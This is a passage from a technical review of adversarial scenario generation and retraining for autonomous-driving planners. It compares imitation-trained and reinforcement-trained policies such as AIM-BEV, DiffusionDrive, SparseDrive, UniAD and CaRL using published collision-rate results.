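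On a harder version of the Longest6 benchmark, CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, scored 64 out of 100, only two points more than PlanT, which was trained to imitate a rule-based expert. CaRL also hit vehicles about a sixth less often than PlanT. The expert itself scored 73. Two older reinforcement-learning planners, Roach and Think2Drive, scored 22 and 7 and hit vehicles more than five times as often as PlanT. Results therefore varied much more among the reinforcement-learning planners than between CaRL and PlanT.

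Jaeger and colleagues compared CaRL with imitation planners in nuPlan, first with other cars replaying their recorded movements, then with cars that reacted to the ego vehicle.

| Planner | Score, recorded traffic | Score, reacting traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Route completion, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.6 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 77.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 | 94.2 | 85.9 |
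| CaRL (reinforcement) | 91.3 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 91.3 |

The imitation planners lost 7 to 9 points when the traffic reacted, while CaRL lost less than one. Much of the imitation planners' loss came from slower progress, and PlanTF's collision score improved from 94.2 to 95.2. Reacting traffic seems to make imitation planners hesitate or get stuck more than it makes them crash, so these results are weak evidence about how they would respond to an attack.

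The dangerous encounters in the CARLA test were scripted, and CaRL had trained on all seven types in the same towns. One of its two main failures was being rear-ended when a third car ran a red light. Jaeger and colleagues didn't search for traffic that would make CaRL crash, so its score can't be compared with KING's success rate.

Another approach is self-play, in which copies of a policy drive the surrounding cars and all of them learn from rewards. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented the best-known example, Gigaflow, in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). *SHRED* (2026) describes Gigaflow as one policy for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that learns without human demonstrations. Self-play produces far more near misses than careful human driving, especially early in training, when all the cars drive badly. However, *SPACeR* (2025) warns that the resulting policies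 can drift from human behaviour and may not coordinate safely with people.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) applied Gigaflow's ideas to a map of Tartu, Estonia. It reports that the policies negotiated junctions without collisions in constructed scenarios but relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. An adversary would probably exploit this, since it never gives way.

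Self-play also needs varied training situations. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports at-fault collision rates in traffic that follows a standard car-following model. After self-play on 10 maps, the policy caused a collision in 42.8% of tests, compared with 5.8% after training on 1,000 maps and 3.8% on 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the 10-map training lowered the rate to 33.1%. Evidently, a policy trained from rewards can suffer when its training leaves out some situations, just as a clone can, and a small amount of imitation can help.

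### Attacks on reinforcement-trained policies

Attacks on observations can also defeat policies trained by reinforcement learning. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained several such policies to turn left across oncoming traffic in a simulator, controlling only the car's acceleration. A learned adversary then slightly altered the data each policy received about the car's own motion and the six nearest vehicles, to cause a collision several steps later.

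Without an attack, policies trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, completed every turn. Under the smallest attack, PPO's success rate fell to 41.3%, while SAC's stayed at 99.2%. Under the largest attack, PPO's fell to 1.0% and SAC's to 6.5%, so the large gap between the algorithms nearly disappeared. A policy that Fan and colleagues trained against such an adversary still completed 87.2% of turns under the largest attack.

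Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, describe earlier work in which a few well-timed changes by an adversary were about as effective as continuous ones. They limit the number of changes their own adversary can make, so it has to learn when a mistake would be most dangerous. Timing matters in traffic too, as the lead car's sudden braking showed, but their experiments altered the policy's observations rather than the other cars' behaviour, and included no imitation-trained policy for comparison.

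The Adv-BMT experiments did change the traffic, and some drives by the reinforcement-trained agents ended in collisions. Those agents had trained without adversaries, so they had much the same gap in experience as AIM-BEV.

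## How the policy's design changes the scenarios that defeat it

Two policies trained on the same recordings can crash in different situations. They may receive different inputs, choose a path in different ways, or run inside different hand-written code. Researchers can look for differences in how they fail by running the same search method against both policies and comparing the scenarios it produces.

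Seyam and colleagues did this with DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, which both plan from camera images. They then retrained each planner on the scenes aimed at the other.

### Attacking a copy of the planning head

An attack on a camera-based planner normally needs new images for every trial. Seyam and colleagues' renderer takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor to produce one 5.4-second clip from six cameras, and each attack needs about 60 trials. They estimate that generating 50 scenes this way would take roughly 4,300 hours. They therefore attacked a surrogate, a stand-in for the planner that needs no images. The search then took about 30 hours per planner, plus 70 hours to render the finished scenes.

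In both planners, a perception network turns images into internal features, and a planning head turns those features into a path. The surrogate contains an exact copy of the planning head, $f_{\text{head}}$, with its weights frozen. A small adapter, $A_\theta$, replaces the perception network. It takes a bird's-eye-view description $b$ of the scene, which gives the true positions and recent motion of other road users, the lanes, the car's own motion and the navigation command. The surrogate's planned path is

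$$\hat{\pi}(b) = f_{\text{head}}\big(A_\theta(b)\big).$$

To train the adapter, the researchers ran the real planner on nuScenes and recorded its features $c$ and its planned path $\tau$. Training then minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lVert A_\theta(b) - c \rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\lVert \hat{\pi}(b) - \tau \rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term makes the adapter produce the features the head would have received from the cameras. The second brings the surrogate's path close to the real planner's.

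The search adjusts the adversary's steering and acceleration so that the adversary reaches a point on the surrogate's planned path at the same time as the ego vehicle. KING left the victim out of its gradient, but this gradient passes through the copied head, so the search can exploit how one particular planner responds to a small change in the adversary's motion.

Repeated gradient searches tend to end in the same kind of crash. To get more variety, Seyam and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts solutions into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Their grid sorts attacks into five ranges of time gap at contact and five ranges of approach angle, and each cell keeps the attack that comes closest to the ego vehicle. A cut-in and a head-on approach fall into different cells, so neither can displace the other.

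### Cut-ins against one planner, a mixture against the other

Seyam and colleagues used a fixed rule to sort the attacks into six types by the adversary's position and heading relative to the ego vehicle. Most attacks on DiffusionDrive were cut-ins, and almost none were head-on. The attacks on SparseDrive were spread over cut-ins, head-on approaches and cars braking in front. Because the same search produced a wider mix against SparseDrive, the researchers conclude that cut-ins are a particular weakness of DiffusionDrive.

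DiffusionDrive crashed in 57% of NeuroNCAP's frontal runs, and its frontal score of 3.22 was lower than SparseDrive's 3.69, so the lack of head-on attacks doesn't show that it handles oncoming cars well. The last step of the search may explain the mismatch. The researchers kept only the attack from each starting scene that came closest to the ego vehicle, which discards most of the variety in the grid. If cut-ins usually come slightly closer than head-on approaches, nearly all the surviving attacks will be cut-ins, even if both types are dangerous.

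Errors in the surrogate may also have affected the mix. The published rates imply that the real DiffusionDrive planned a path into a collision in about 68 of 5,119 ordinary nuScenes samples. Its surrogate predicted 37 of these collisions, plus about 18 that the real planner didn't have. SparseDrive's surrogate predicted 47 of that planner's roughly 82 collisions.

In the finished scenes, DiffusionDrive collided with the adversary in 26 of the 50 aimed at it, and SparseDrive in 32 of 50. The attack types therefore describe what defeats the two surrogates, but only some of the scenes also defeat the real planners.

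### Retraining each planner on the other's scenes

If the two planners have different weaknesses, scenes aimed at one should be less useful for retraining the other. Seyam and colleagues retrained each planner on both sets of 50 scenes and measured collision rates on NeuroNCAP.

| Scenes used for retraining | SparseDrive's collision rate | DiffusionDrive's collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
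| Aimed at SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Aimed at DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

Retraining DiffusionDrive on its own scenes lowered its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, while retraining it on SparseDrive's scenes lowered the rate by 6.7. Each figure is an average over three runs, and every run on a planner's own scenes scored higher than every run on the other planner's scenes.

SparseDrive depended much less on scenes aimed at it, gaining 15.8 points from them and 12.3 from DiffusionDrive's. Seyam and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from targeting a specific planner and not from adversarial data in general. That fits DiffusionDrive's results fairly well, but SparseDrive got more than three quarters of the same benefit from scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive.

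The mix of attack types could explain part of DiffusionDrive's result, since SparseDrive's scenes contained a smaller share of cut-ins. Retraining DiffusionDrive on an equal number of cut-ins aimed at each planner would test this. But the type of attack doesn't reliably predict what a planner learns. When each planner trained on its own scenes, DiffusionDrive's frontal score rose by 0.64 even though its scenes included hardly any head-on attacks, while SparseDrive's rose by only 0.32 even though its scenes did include them.

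The experiment covers two planners, and the retraining updated different layers at different learning rates. The three runs also appear to reuse one set of scenes per planner, so they don't show how much the result would change with a second search. Seyam and colleagues expect a better surrogate to reveal a larger advantage for targeted scenes. It might reveal a smaller one if both planners share the collisions that the current surrogates miss.

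### Attacks that also defeat other drivers

Other researchers have measured transfer more simply, by checking whether an attack developed against one driver also makes another crash. *AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) generates dangerous traffic with two models. A diffusion model trained on nuScenes produces plausible movements for all the surrounding cars, and a much smaller reward model steers those movements towards a collision. Only the reward model needs adjusting to attack a new driver. In tests, up to 90 steps of adjustment against each new driver raised that driver's collision rate.

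The AdvDiffuser paper compares its method with STRIVE, with AdvSim, which searches for harmful movements of individual cars, and with Adv-RL, which trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. The policies under attack, which controlled the ego vehicle, included a simple rule-based planner and two learned traffic models, SimNet and TrafficSim. The table shows how often the ego vehicle collided, by the policy driving it and the policy the attack was tuned on.

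| Attack method | Rule-based driver, attack tuned on it | Rule-based driver, attack tuned on SimNet | SimNet driver, attack tuned on rule-based | TrafficSim driver, attack tuned on rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 18.5% | 16.2% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| STRIVE | 10.3% | 9.6% | 18.5% | 16.4% |
| Adv-RL | 10.6% | 10.7% | 22.3% | 20.7% |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 17.1% |

The rule-based planner was the hardest to defeat. Its collision rate under transferred attacks ranged from 9.6% to 16.2%, compared with 15.5% to 33.3% for the learned drivers. The learned drivers crashed more often than the rule-based planner under all four methods, even when the methods had been tuned on the rule-based planner. The simplest explanation is that the learned drivers were worse overall. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the learned drivers crashed without an attack, so the table can't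 show how many of these crashes the attacks caused.

The rule-based planner did have a control, in which the other cars repeated their recorded movements and the planner collided in 8.5% of scenes. If the test set had 426 scenes, which fits most of the published percentages, the control produced 36 collisions, STRIVE 44 and AdvDiffuser 47. AdvDiffuser's collision rate held steady when the researchers tuned it on a different driver, but that rate was only slightly above the control's to begin with. Recorded cars don't yield to the ego vehicle, however, so some of the control's collisions might not happen in traffic that reacts.

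Xie and colleagues suggest that an attack works best on a driver whose structure resembles the attacker's model, because the attacker can predict that driver's movements better. AdvSim and Adv-RL both build on SimNet, and in most comparisons they were more effective against SimNet than against the other learned drivers. STRIVE is a counterexample, since it searches within TrafficSim's internal representation, yet TrafficSim crashed less often under STRIVE than the other learned drivers did.

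In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four camera-based planners on 156 generated scenes. The adversary passes close to the ego vehicle's recorded path without touching it, so every scene has at least one safe solution. They also re-rendered the original nuScenes scenes without an adversary to check how much the artificial images affected the planners.

| Planner | Collision rate, real images | Collision rate, rendered images, no adversary | Collision rate, rendered images, adversary |
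|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.107% | 0.156% | 1.026% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.099% | 0.163% | 1.671% |

VAD's collision rate with the adversary was 27 times its rate on real images. The reported figure of 26.1 is the increase divided by the original rate. Compared with rendered images, which are the better baseline, collision rates were 7 to 19 times as high, with VAD again the most affected and SparseDrive the least. These rates come from open-loop predictions, not closed-loop crashes.

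To measure transfer, Xu and colleagues selected the scenes in which one planner failed, then checked how often the other three failed in them. They repeated this for each planner and report that a substantial portion of the scenes defeated other planners too. They selected the scenes after the search had finished, so no scene was aimed at any planner.

A scene contains about 39 samples, and a single predicted collision counts as a failure. If VAD's 7.05% collision rate were spread randomly over the samples, it would fail in 94% of scenes, whichever ones the researchers selected. Real failures cluster, so the true share is lower. Even so, shared failures are evidence of transfer only if they occur more often than each planner's failure rate over all 156 scenes would predict.

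The planners may also share failures because they were trained on the same data. In one Challenger scene, a car passes UniAD on the right. UniAD predicts that the car will turn right and doesn't yield. Xu and colleagues attribute this prediction to the training recordings, in which cars in the right-hand lane usually turn right. The other three planners were trained on the same recordings, so they could have learned to make the same prediction despite their different designs.

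CARS, which compares crashes against a careful reference driver, seems to transfer best of all. Xiao and colleagues trained its adversary against one diffusion planner, then tested it unchanged against two others. The share of crashes that the reference driver would have avoided barely changed, from 88.7% to 87.8% and 86.0%. The number of these crashes fell more, from 362 to 158 and 271. These are drops of more than half and about a quarter in the adversary's effect, if each planner drove the same number of scenes.

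The share probably held steady because it mainly reflects the adversary's gentle driving. The CARS adversary also keeps reacting during the test, so it can adjust to a new planner, whereas a scene aimed at SparseDrive is fixed once rendered. All three planners generate their paths by diffusion, so the test provides little evidence about very different designs.

### Why the transfer results can agree

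Challenger and CARS suggest that attacks transfer well, but DiffusionDrive's retraining results suggest otherwise. These findings are compatible because an attack can crash a second planner without exposing that planner's typical weakness or providing useful training data.

Suppose planner A crashes in 40% of attempted cut-ins and 40% of head-on approaches, and planner B crashes in 60% of cut-ins and 20% of head-on approaches. Both types work equally well against A, so half of the scenes from a search against A are cut-ins. Those scenes make B crash in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% of cases, the same rate as A. Measured by crash rate, the scenes transfer perfectly, even though a search against B would produce mostly cut-ins. If B trains on A's scenes, only half of them address its main problem.

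A scene can be useful for training even if the planner doesn't crash in it. About half of the scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive didn't make it collide, but each included an escape path that kept well clear of the adversary, so the planner could still learn from them. The crash rate on borrowed scenes is therefore a poor guide to how much a planner would gain from training on them.

### What the policy receives

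AIM-BEV and TransFuser, the two policies KING attacked, failed in similar ways despite their different inputs. Both plan using input from a single moment, which may affect how they fail more than the type of sensor does.

Adding a history to the policy's input gives the adversary something else to exploit. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) attacked networks that predict other road users' movements from their past paths. The adversary drives a slightly altered but physically possible path, chosen so that the network mispredicts its next move or that of a different car. A planner that relies on the prediction may then brake unnecessarily or drive into a gap that is about to close. In simulation, the attack caused collisions and made vehicles leave the road.

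Cao and colleagues attacked two predictors: Trajectron++, which processes each car's past motion and the interactions between cars separately, and AgentFormer, which processes them together. The attack raised standard measures of prediction error by more than 50%. It would have no effect on AIM-BEV, because AIM-BEV has no memory of how a car reached its current position. This also makes AIM-BEV more vulnerable to sudden braking.

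Seyam and colleagues' method can't find weaknesses that depend on the cameras. The surrogate receives every car's true position, so hiding the adversary behind a lorry or keeping it where detection is poor doesn't help the search. If DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive differ in what they fail to detect, that difference wouldn't appear in the attack types.

### One path or a choice of paths

AIM-BEV outputs a single path. Suppose a stopped car blocks the middle of a wide road, and half of the demonstrations pass it 2 m to the left and half 2 m to the right. A network trained with squared error on a single output minimizes its loss by planning the average path, which runs straight into the car. AIM-BEV's L1 loss doesn't prevent this, since every position between the two paths gives the same loss. An obstacle with two good ways around it is therefore a natural test for a policy that outputs a single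 path.

DiffusionDrive avoids the averaging by keeping several candidate paths and picking one, so the risk is now that it picks the wrong one. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studied four planners that score a fixed set of candidates, from DiffusionDrive's small set to a vocabulary of 16,384 paths. Each planner picks the highest-scoring path, with no geometric safety check afterwards. If a safe path scores 0.51 and an unsafe one 0.49, a slight change in the input can reverse the order and produce a completely different manoeuvre.

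Bouzidi and colleagues reversed such choices by altering pixels in one camera's image, and the resulting collision rates were 26% to 51%. Image perturbations made for one network often work to some extent on others, but a driver can't produce them by steering. A car hesitating at the edge of the lane might have a similar effect, making the planner switch between braking and overtaking at each step without completing either. This is an inference from how these planners choose, since Bouzidi and colleagues didn't change the traffic in their experiments.

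CARS allows a rough comparison of output forms. Its main victim is a diffusion planner that predicts a mixture of eight distributions at each step, and one of the replacements is a diffusion planner that predicts a single distribution. The replacement crashed 180 times, compared with 408 for the main victim, as calculated from the published shares. The simpler output may be safer, or the adversary may have learned to exploit the mixture it trained against. Training a new adversary against the simpler planner would help separate the two explanations.

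None of this explains why DiffusionDrive attracted cut-ins. SparseDrive also chooses among scored candidates, so that feature can't fully explain the difference. SparseDrive's released pipeline also lowers the scores of candidates likely to hit something, which could change which attacks succeed even if the networks learned the same things.

### Rules and controllers around the network

Wong and colleagues listed the inputs and outputs of nine public CARLA agents. Six predict waypoints, while others, such as Rails, output driving commands directly. Seven receive GPS target points along the route. Two of the three agents that Wong and colleagues attacked, NEAT and TCP, also use those points in a hand-written rule. If the direction of the network's waypoints differs too much from the direction of the next target point, the agent ignores the waypoints and steers towards the target.

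The researchers tested this rule by replacing the network's steering direction with a constant left turn, the worst steering error an attack could cause. The cars stayed in their lanes until the researchers switched the rules off. The rules don't restrict speed in the same way, which helps explain why the image patches could stop these cars but not steer them off course.

An adversary in traffic can exploit the same gap by cutting in or braking, since both require the ego vehicle to change speed. The rule might even help an adversary that blocks the lane. Driving around it means steering away from the next target point, and the rule could undo a correct swerve by pulling the ego vehicle back. Wong and colleagues didn't test this, but they note earlier evidence that GPS-based rules cause errors in ordinary driving.

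Explicit collision checks change which scenarios defeat a policy in a more predictable way. UniAD's post-processing and Look's replacement planner both helped most with stationary cars, and the replacement planner did not help against cars that steered at the ego vehicle. Such checks work well when the other vehicle will be where the system expects it. Against a system with such a check, a late turn would be a more effective attack than a parked car, whether or not the system's network learned by imitation.

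## Retraining on generated scenarios as a test of cause

If an imitation-trained planner crashes because its training recordings lack dangerous encounters, adding such encounters should make it crash less, even if it still learns by imitation. Researchers can test this by generating dangerous scenes, finding a safe way through each one, and training the planner to copy those solutions. The planner keeps the same inputs, network and loss, and only the demonstrations change.

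A fall in collisions would show that better demonstrations can prevent those crashes. It wouldn't rule out the imitation loss as a cause, because a loss that penalised collisions might have achieved the same result with fewer examples. If collisions didn't fall, the labels might be poor or the training too short.

The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts any later refinement of an imitation-trained policy as post-training, whether with demonstrations or rewards. Refinement with rewards changes the objective, and usually the traffic as well, so on its own it's a poor test of whether data were missing.

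### KING's retraining of AIM-BEV

Hanselmann and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022. They collected about 300 scenarios in which KING had made AIM-BEV crash but the privileged expert had avoided a collision. They held out a fifth of these for testing, ensuring that no ego starting position appeared in both sets, and continued training AIM-BEV on the rest with the same L1 loss.

| Further training on | Collisions, held-out KING scenarios | Collisions, hand-written Town10 scenarios | Route completion, Town10 |
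|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary data | 57.1% | 19.5% | 95.7% |
| KING scenarios | 28.6% | 6.1% | 91.9% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 94.4% |

The initial collision rate is 100% by construction because every held-out scenario was a crash that KING had already found. Retraining on more ordinary driving lowered the rate to 57.1%. This was possible because the adversaries' paths were fixed once the search ended. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 5 m/s and meets a crossing car after eight seconds. A retrained policy that drives 10% slower is then 4 m further back, roughly a car's length, so the other car may pass in front of it even if the policy has learned nothing about yielding. The dangerous scenes therefore account only for the fall from 57.1% to 28.6%.

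The Town10 junctions are a better test because nobody had tuned them to AIM-BEV. Retraining on ordinary data didn't help there, but retraining on the mixed data cut collisions from about 14 of the 82 routes to about 7. The expert collides on 3, so the mixed data closed roughly two thirds of the gap between AIM-BEV and the expert. Because the training loss was unchanged, this is good evidence that missing demonstrations caused many of the crashes. But the averages cover three evaluation runs and don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

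Training AIM-BEV on KING scenarios alone gave the fewest collisions in Town10 but slightly reduced route completion. Mixing in ordinary data restored route completion but led to one or two more collisions.

### Four kinds of training scene

KING's experiment doesn't show which property of the new scenes matters. Seyam and colleagues compared four recipes for new scenes on SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, using 50 scenes per recipe and the same video renderer and training procedure throughout. They froze perception and updated only layers in the planning head. The new scenes made up about 13.6% of the training samples, and the rest were ordinary nuScenes driving.

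| Recipe | Other vehicle | Label | SparseDrive's collision rate | DiffusionDrive's collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | – | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery | None added; only the ego vehicle's path varies | Human path that returns to normal driving | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted | Stationary or oncoming | Path from a learned expert | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Untargeted | Passes close to the recorded path | Recorded path, which doesn't react | 19.1% | 38.8% |
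| Targeted | Attacks this planner's surrogate | Computed escape | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The collision rates come from NeuroNCAP and are averages over three training runs. Recovery scenes address the distribution shift that the policy's own errors cause, while the other three recipes change the traffic. For SparseDrive, any dangerous traffic helped more than recovery data. For DiffusionDrive, only the targeted scenes made a clear difference. Its three runs with recovery data had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, larger than the 2.8-point improvement.

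Fifty scenes may be too few to show what recovery data can do. The recipe follows *SimScale* (2025), which trains planners on a mix of real and simulated driving and, by Seyam and colleagues' count, used 147,000 recovery scenes. The experiment also lacked a run with further training on ordinary nuScenes data alone, the control that proved important in KING. Some of the improvement in every row could therefore come from the extra training, although the modest results with recovery data suggest that this share is small.

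The benefit of targeting depended on the policy and the scenario type. In frontal scenarios, SparseDrive scored lower after retraining on targeted scenes (4.01 out of 5) than on scripted (4.13) or untargeted ones (4.28). Targeted scenes still gave it the best overall score, mainly because of side scenarios, where it scored 4.91 with targeted scenes and 4.14 with scripted ones. The scripts contained no crossing vehicles, so the targeted scenes' broader coverage may explain part of that gap. DiffusionDrive did better with targeted scenes in all three scenario types.

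### The choice of escape label

The recipes also differ in their labels. In an untargeted scene, a car comes dangerously close, but the label trains the planner to continue as before, so this is hardly a fair test of untargeted traffic. To separate the effect of the label from that of the scene, Seyam and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive on the scripted scenes with three different labels.

With the first label, which came from an expert that refines paths proposed by a diffusion model trained on nuPlan, DiffusionDrive collided in 34.3% of runs. The collision rate was 33.1% when the label was always to brake as hard as possible, and 30.8% with the computed escape, which maximises clearance from the other vehicle. Switching from the learned expert to the computed escape accounts for about 3.5 points of the 15.1-point difference in collision rate between the scripted and targeted recipes.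 The other 11.6 points come from the scenes.

DiffusionDrive's rate was also 30.8% after retraining on scenes aimed at SparseDrive, so attacks aimed at another planner helped it no more than scripted scenes with good labels.

Always braking does nearly as well as a computed escape because stopping usually avoids the collision when only one vehicle poses a threat and there is no cross traffic. On Challenger, the open-loop test, always braking had the highest predicted collision rate of the three labels (1.32%, against 0.78% for the learned expert and 1.00% for the computed escape). Seyam and colleagues attribute this to scenes that require an evasive path instead of a stop.

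Open-loop scores would have picked the wrong recipe. Untargeted scenes gave DiffusionDrive its lowest Challenger collision rate, 0.63%, and its highest closed-loop rate, 38.8%.

### CriticalScenes: learning the response without avoiding the crash

Theocharous and colleagues tested a combination missing from that comparison: threats that don't target a particular planner, with labels that show the ego vehicle evading them. Their method, CriticalScenes, rebuilds nuScenes drives in 3D and sends one of the recorded vehicles towards a point on the ego vehicle's recorded path. The label is either a swerve computed by a path-planning algorithm or braking along the original route. They retrained UniAD and SparseDrive on 100 such scenarios mixed with 100 real scenes, again with perception frozen.

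UniAD appeared to learn the responses very well. In 20 held-out scenarios, retraining reduced the average distance between its planned position three seconds ahead and the reference from 16.77 m to 1.99 m. Predicted collisions at three seconds fell from 9.64% to 3.63%. In closed loop on NeuroNCAP, however, its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. With 2,000 runs per model, one would expect a difference of about that size by chance.

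| NeuroNCAP collision rate | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, before | 33.1% | 90.2% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, retrained | 23.1% | 94.0% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, before | 56.3% | 69.0% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, extra candidate paths only | 61.0% | 74.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, extra paths and retrained | 19.7% | 50.6% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

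The open-loop improvement probably overstates what UniAD learned about evasion. Before retraining, its plan was 7.18 m off after one second. Braking at 9 m/s² for one second leaves a car only 4.5 m behind where it would have been at a steady speed, so failing to brake can't explain an error that large. SparseDrive, which hadn't trained on these scenes either, was off by 0.63 m. Something else about the generated data, perhaps the images or the inputs describing the car's own motion, seems to have disrupted UniAD's planning, and much of the improvement may have come from adapting to that data.

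After retraining, UniAD hit fewer stationary vehicles but slightly more oncoming ones, even though 39 of the 100 training scenarios included swerving around a head-on threat. Theocharous and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that SparseDrive benefited more because they gave it new candidate paths for evasive manoeuvres, while UniAD had to fit the new behaviour into its existing way of planning.

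Policy-induced shift is another possible cause. The training images show the scene only from positions along the escape path. If UniAD starts to swerve half a second late, it reaches positions that have no labels, and no open-loop test would reveal the problem. But SparseDrive's training data had the same gap, so this can't be the whole explanation.

After retraining, SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half, with decreases in all three scenario types. Adding nine candidate paths to its original 18 made it perform worse until it learned in training when to use them, so the extra paths alone didn't produce the gain. There is no run that retrains SparseDrive with only its original 18 paths, which would show whether it needed the new ones.

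Two details make the result less certain. Closed-loop performance peaked after the second of five passes over the data, and the researchers reported that version. If they chose it by its NeuroNCAP results, 28.2% is somewhat optimistic. That figure is also nearly the same as the rate Seyam and colleagues measured for SparseDrive before any retraining, so the size of the gain depends on which of the two conflicting baselines is right.

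### Adversaries that keep learning

None of these three studies reports a new search against the retrained planner. A policy may learn to handle the attacks in its training set and remain just as easy to defeat with new ones. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) tested for this problem with the imitation-trained follower from their lead-car experiment. They trained the follower and the lead car at the same time, then trained five new adversaries against the finished follower.

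The lead car learned from rewards by minimising a loss $\mathcal{L}_A$. The follower's training pushed the same loss up, so it needed neither expert labels nor a reward of its own. The lead car received the follower's pedal action $a$ as an input, which let the researchers calculate how a change in that action would affect $\mathcal{L}_A$. The follower minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\mathcal{L}_A + \lambda\,\lvert a - a_{\text{IL}}\rvert ,$$

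where $a_{\text{IL}}$ is what the original imitation policy would have done in the same situation. This second term, the distillation loss, discourages the follower from abandoning its normal driving.

| How the follower trained | Collisions with new adversaries, per 2,500 episodes | Average time gap, ordinary driving | Collisions, ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 800 | 2.0 s | 0 |
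| One fixed adversary, no distillation | 0 | 21.1 s | 0 |
| One fixed adversary | 2,490 | 3.3 s | 55 |
| One learning adversary | 1,150 | 2.0 s | 0 |
| 5 learning adversaries | 456 | 2.0 s | 0 |
| 25 learning adversaries | 78 | 2.0 s | 0 |
| 50 learning adversaries | 320 | 2.0 s | 0 |

Without the distillation loss, the follower avoided every collision by staying almost 600 m behind. With the loss, training against a fixed adversary produced a follower that new adversaries could hit in nearly every episode, and that also crashed in ordinary driving. Results improved only when several adversaries learned alongside the follower. Kuutti and colleagues think training with 50 adversaries worked less well than training with 25 because they kept the total number of episodes constant, so the follower may have had too little practice against each adversary to learn to counter it.

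The fixed-adversary result is a reason for caution about KING and the two nuScenes studies, but those studies trained on dozens or hundreds of different scenes with a safe response for each. The follower trained against only one opponent and had no expert to copy.

The lead-car experiment left open whether the imitation follower crashed because of its limited inputs and lack of memory. ARC kept the same network and inputs and still removed 90% of the collisions, so the follower had enough information to avoid most of them. It remains unclear whether the follower lacked the right demonstrations or the right objective, because ARC changed both the traffic and the loss.

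*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) extends the idea to full traffic scenes. Its method, ADV-0, takes turns training the adversary and the driving policy. A traffic model proposes several paths for the adversary, and the method estimates the total reward $\hat{J}_k$ that the policy would earn against each path $k$, using the policy's recent drives. It then picks a path with probability

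$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\hat{J}_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\hat{J}_j/\tau}} .$$

A small $\tau$ nearly always selects the most harmful path, and a large one allows more variety. Training also shifts the traffic model toward paths that lower the policy's reward, within limits that keep it close to real traffic. The driving policy then trains on the resulting scenes by reinforcement learning, and the cycle repeats.

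The experiments include two learned planners, PlanTF and SMART. SMART generates paths step by step. After ADV-0 training, PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both still did slightly worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning from the start. The paper attributes this partly to the fact that cloned planners have difficulty recovering from unfamiliar states, and partly to the delay between planning a path and acting on it.

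### Better data or a different objective

A clean comparison would train one planner in four ways, by imitation and by reward, each in ordinary and in adversarial traffic. KING covers the two imitation cases for AIM-BEV, and ADV-0 covers the two reward cases, but for other policies. Policies trained on recorded traffic crashed in 32.0% of runs, averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms and five test settings, compared with 24.0% for those trained with ADV-0. Training in adversarial traffic therefore helps under either objective, as one would expect if missing experience is a large part of the problem and is not peculiar to imitation.

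The PlanTF and SMART results can't be divided this way, because both the traffic and the objective changed. The same is true of *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs risky events from driving logs, generates variations and trains on them with rewards. It reports 45.5% fewer collisions in an industrial simulator and about 200 km of road driving without a human takeover, which is far too short a distance to measure crash risk.

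There is less evidence on what rewards add after good demonstrations. *RefineDrive* (2026) first trains a vision-language-action driver on corrections of its own failures, then applies reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with the paper's safety-oriented reward, starting from the corrected model, improved the NAVSIM score for staying on the road but didn't change the collision and time-to-collision scores. In that case, training on demonstrations had apparently already reduced collisions as far as either method could, at least in traffic that doesn't react.

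*CRAFT* (2026) supports the opposite view. It fine-tunes several kinds of planner with rewards and concludes that scoring hypothetical actions isn't enough in safety-critical events without corrections from actual interaction. UniAD's results after CriticalScenes are consistent with that, since it copied the right responses on fixed data but failed when its own actions determined what came next. Letting UniAD drive in those scenes and using the path planner to generate new labels, as in DAgger, could show whether UniAD needs a reward or only closed-loop demonstrations. In Lu and colleagues' Waymo experiments, the choice of training data mattered about as much as the added reward, though no car in those experiments was trying to cause a crash.

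### Costs to normal driving

Seyam and colleagues found that retraining on dangerous scenes had little effect on the planners' performance on ordinary nuScenes recordings, where it could have made them overly cautious. SparseDrive's average distance from the human path rose from 0.61 m to 0.67 m, DiffusionDrive's stayed at about 0.58 m, and neither planner's predicted collision rate rose.

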